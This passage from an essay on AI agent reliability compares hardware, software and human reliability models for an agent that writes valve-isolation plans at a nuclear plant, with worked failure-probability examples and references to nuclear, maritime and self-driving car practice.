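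This limit applies less to agents because testers can run many copies at once. The usual rule requires 3 million error-free runs to show that the failure probability is below one in a million. Those runs would cost $300,000 at ten cents each, which a nuclear plant can afford, or $30 million at ten dollars each for a long task. But the plant may not have 3 million realistic examples of the plans it will need over the coming years, so for a cheap agent the operational profile is a harder problem than the cost.

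### Software in nuclear risk models

Nuclear analysts have faced this problem since plants began replacing analog controls with digital ones. In a typical probabilistic risk assessment, they give processors, sensors and power supplies ordinary hardware failure rates. They model software failure as a common-cause event that disables every channel running the same program. They usually estimate the probability of that event by engineering judgment, based partly on how carefully the developers wrote and tested the software.

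Suppose a protection system has four identical channels, any of which can shut down the reactor, and the hardware in each fails one time in 1,000. If the hardware failures are independent, all four fail together one time in a trillion. But if the software they share fails one time in 10,000, the whole system fails about one time in 10,000, and a fifth channel wouldn't help. If a separate system without that software fails one time in 1,000, and the two systems are independent, both fail together about one time in ten million. Britain's Sizewell B plant similarly has a computerized primary protection system and a secondary one that doesn't use software.

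The standard IEC 61226 suggests about one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate a plant may claim for a single system with software, even if the developers met the highest quality criteria. This limit is a cautious convention rather than a measurement. It doesn't matter for the isolation agent for now, because the agent's failure rate of one in four is 2,500 times as high.

Nancy Leveson of MIT objects to assigning software a failure probability. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that most accidents involving software come from wrong requirements, with the program doing what its designers asked for. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the automatic system responded to a false sensor reading as Boeing had designed it to. A failure probability for the code would not have reflected that danger. The objection applies even more strongly to AI agents, because nobody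 writes a complete specification of what an agent should do.

### Updates and identical copies

When a mechanic replaces a worn pump with the same type, the old failure records still apply, but updating a program or a model produces something new. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new" after a repair, because developers intend each release to outperform the last. That is reasonable to expect of average performance, but a release can still be worse at one critical job. If a plant installs an update every month, and each has a 2 percent chance of breaking the agent's ability to read valve diagrams, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 22 percent.

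Using identical copies can change how failures are distributed, even when the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are in use and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails per day, and seldom more than five do. If the failures all come from one shared fault, all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. One engineer assigned to correct bad plans could easily handle the independent failures but could not handle 1,000 at once.

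### The agent as an operator

The best reason to borrow from human reliability analysis (HRA) is that some failures begin with a mistaken plan. If the plant's records list the wrong pump for repair, the agent may write a flawless isolation plan for that pump. A failure rate per minute won't explain the mistake, and there may be no fault in the model to correct. An HRA analyst would ask why the plan seemed right, how often the records are wrong, and whether anything later in the job would reveal the mistake. Conditions such as scattered instructions also change an agent's failure rate, as they do a crew's.

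Agents also correct some of their own errors. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer one, and judged that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The newer models still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information.

In HRA, recovery from an error has its own probability, which can have a large effect. Suppose an agent makes one serious error per hour of task time and corrects 80 percent of them. That leaves one uncorrected error every five hours, which gives a half-life of 3.5 hours. If the agent learns to correct 90 percent, the half-life doubles to 6.9 hours, although it makes as many errors as before. A constant failure rate would describe the improvement accurately, but it would not show that the improvement came from better recovery or that it might vanish in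 a job where errors give no visible sign.

Several differences weaken the comparison with people. Testers can run an agent thousands of times, so they have little reason to take an error probability from a table about people. Copies of a model also have the same faults, while two operators with the same training still differ in experience and attention.

An agent's skills are also more uneven than a person's. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. An agent with a 289-minute horizon in software would then have a horizon of 3 to 7 minutes in visual computer use. A person who can complete a five-hour programming job can nearly always use a graphical interface, so an employer can infer one skill from the other. But plant managers can't assume that an agent good at writing isolation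 plans can also read the display that shows whether a valve has closed.

The population of agents is not stable either. An HEP describes a group that changes slowly, such as licensed operators, so a value from the 1980s may still be useful. When METR introduced its larger task set, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. An average over models released in the past three years would describe models that no plant will use again.

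Hamilton's low *k* for people is weak support for the human model, although a falling *k* in agents might suggest that they are becoming more like human workers. Ord notes that *k* has changed little as agents have improved, and Opus 4.5 didn't have the more human value he had expected. The difference between 0.6 and 0.37 could also come from how task difficulty varies for agents and for people, rather than from how either works.

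### Mixed models for ships and vehicles

Analysts of autonomous ships and vehicles face the same choice and often combine approaches. In *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Operation and Safety*, Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) list the tasks of a ship's control system alongside those of the operators on shore. An analyst can trace how a failure on one side affects the other, for example when the ship detects another vessel but alerts the operators too late. The method uses task analysis from HRA but does not assign human error probabilities to the ship. *Incorporating Software Failure in Risk Analysis* (Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, 2020) classifies software failures by what goes wrong with a function, such as missing, late or incorrect output, so an analyst can include them in a risk model without knowing the cause in the code.

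For cars, the hardware approach is more common because fleets record miles and crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they are as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Developers will update the software many times in that period, so the result would describe a mixture of versions, most of them retired. Other researchers cited by Mishra and colleagues have applied models of software improvement to the occasions when California's self-driving test cars handed control back to a person.

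Rabanser and colleagues also favor a mixture. They take four measurements from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of the harm when something goes wrong. They leave severity out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

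A mixture seems right for the isolation agent as well. Suppose that in 10 percent of jobs the agent always fails because it can't read a certain style of drawing, and in another 5 percent it always adopts a wrong plan because the plant's records are misleading. In the other 85 percent of jobs it fails at random 11.8 percent of the time. The total is the 25 percent that the tests found, and two copies would both fail on

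0.10 + 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.118² ≈ 0.16

of jobs. This happens to match the figure from THERP's high dependence, but it also shows what to change. A second attempt, with a check to choose the better plan, helps only with the random failures. A different way of reading drawings would help with the shared fault, and an inspection of the pump before anyone writes the plan would help with the misleading records. Testers can estimate the three shares by running each job many times, then rerunning the jobs that always fail with corrected records.

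| Modeling question | Approach that handles it best | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation: does the result change when the task and conditions stay the same? | Hardware | The failure rate over many runs of each task |
| Shared fault: do all copies fail on the same inputs? | Software, with a common-cause event in the PRA | The failure rate for each kind of input and how often that kind occurs |
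| Context effect: do instructions, tools or workload change the failure rate? | Human reliability analysis, with factors measured on the agent | Failure rates with each condition present, absent and combined with others |
| Wrong plan: does the agent competently do the wrong thing? | Human reliability analysis, especially the search for error-forcing contexts | How often a misleading situation occurs, how often the agent adopts the wrong plan in it, and how often something corrects the plan in time |
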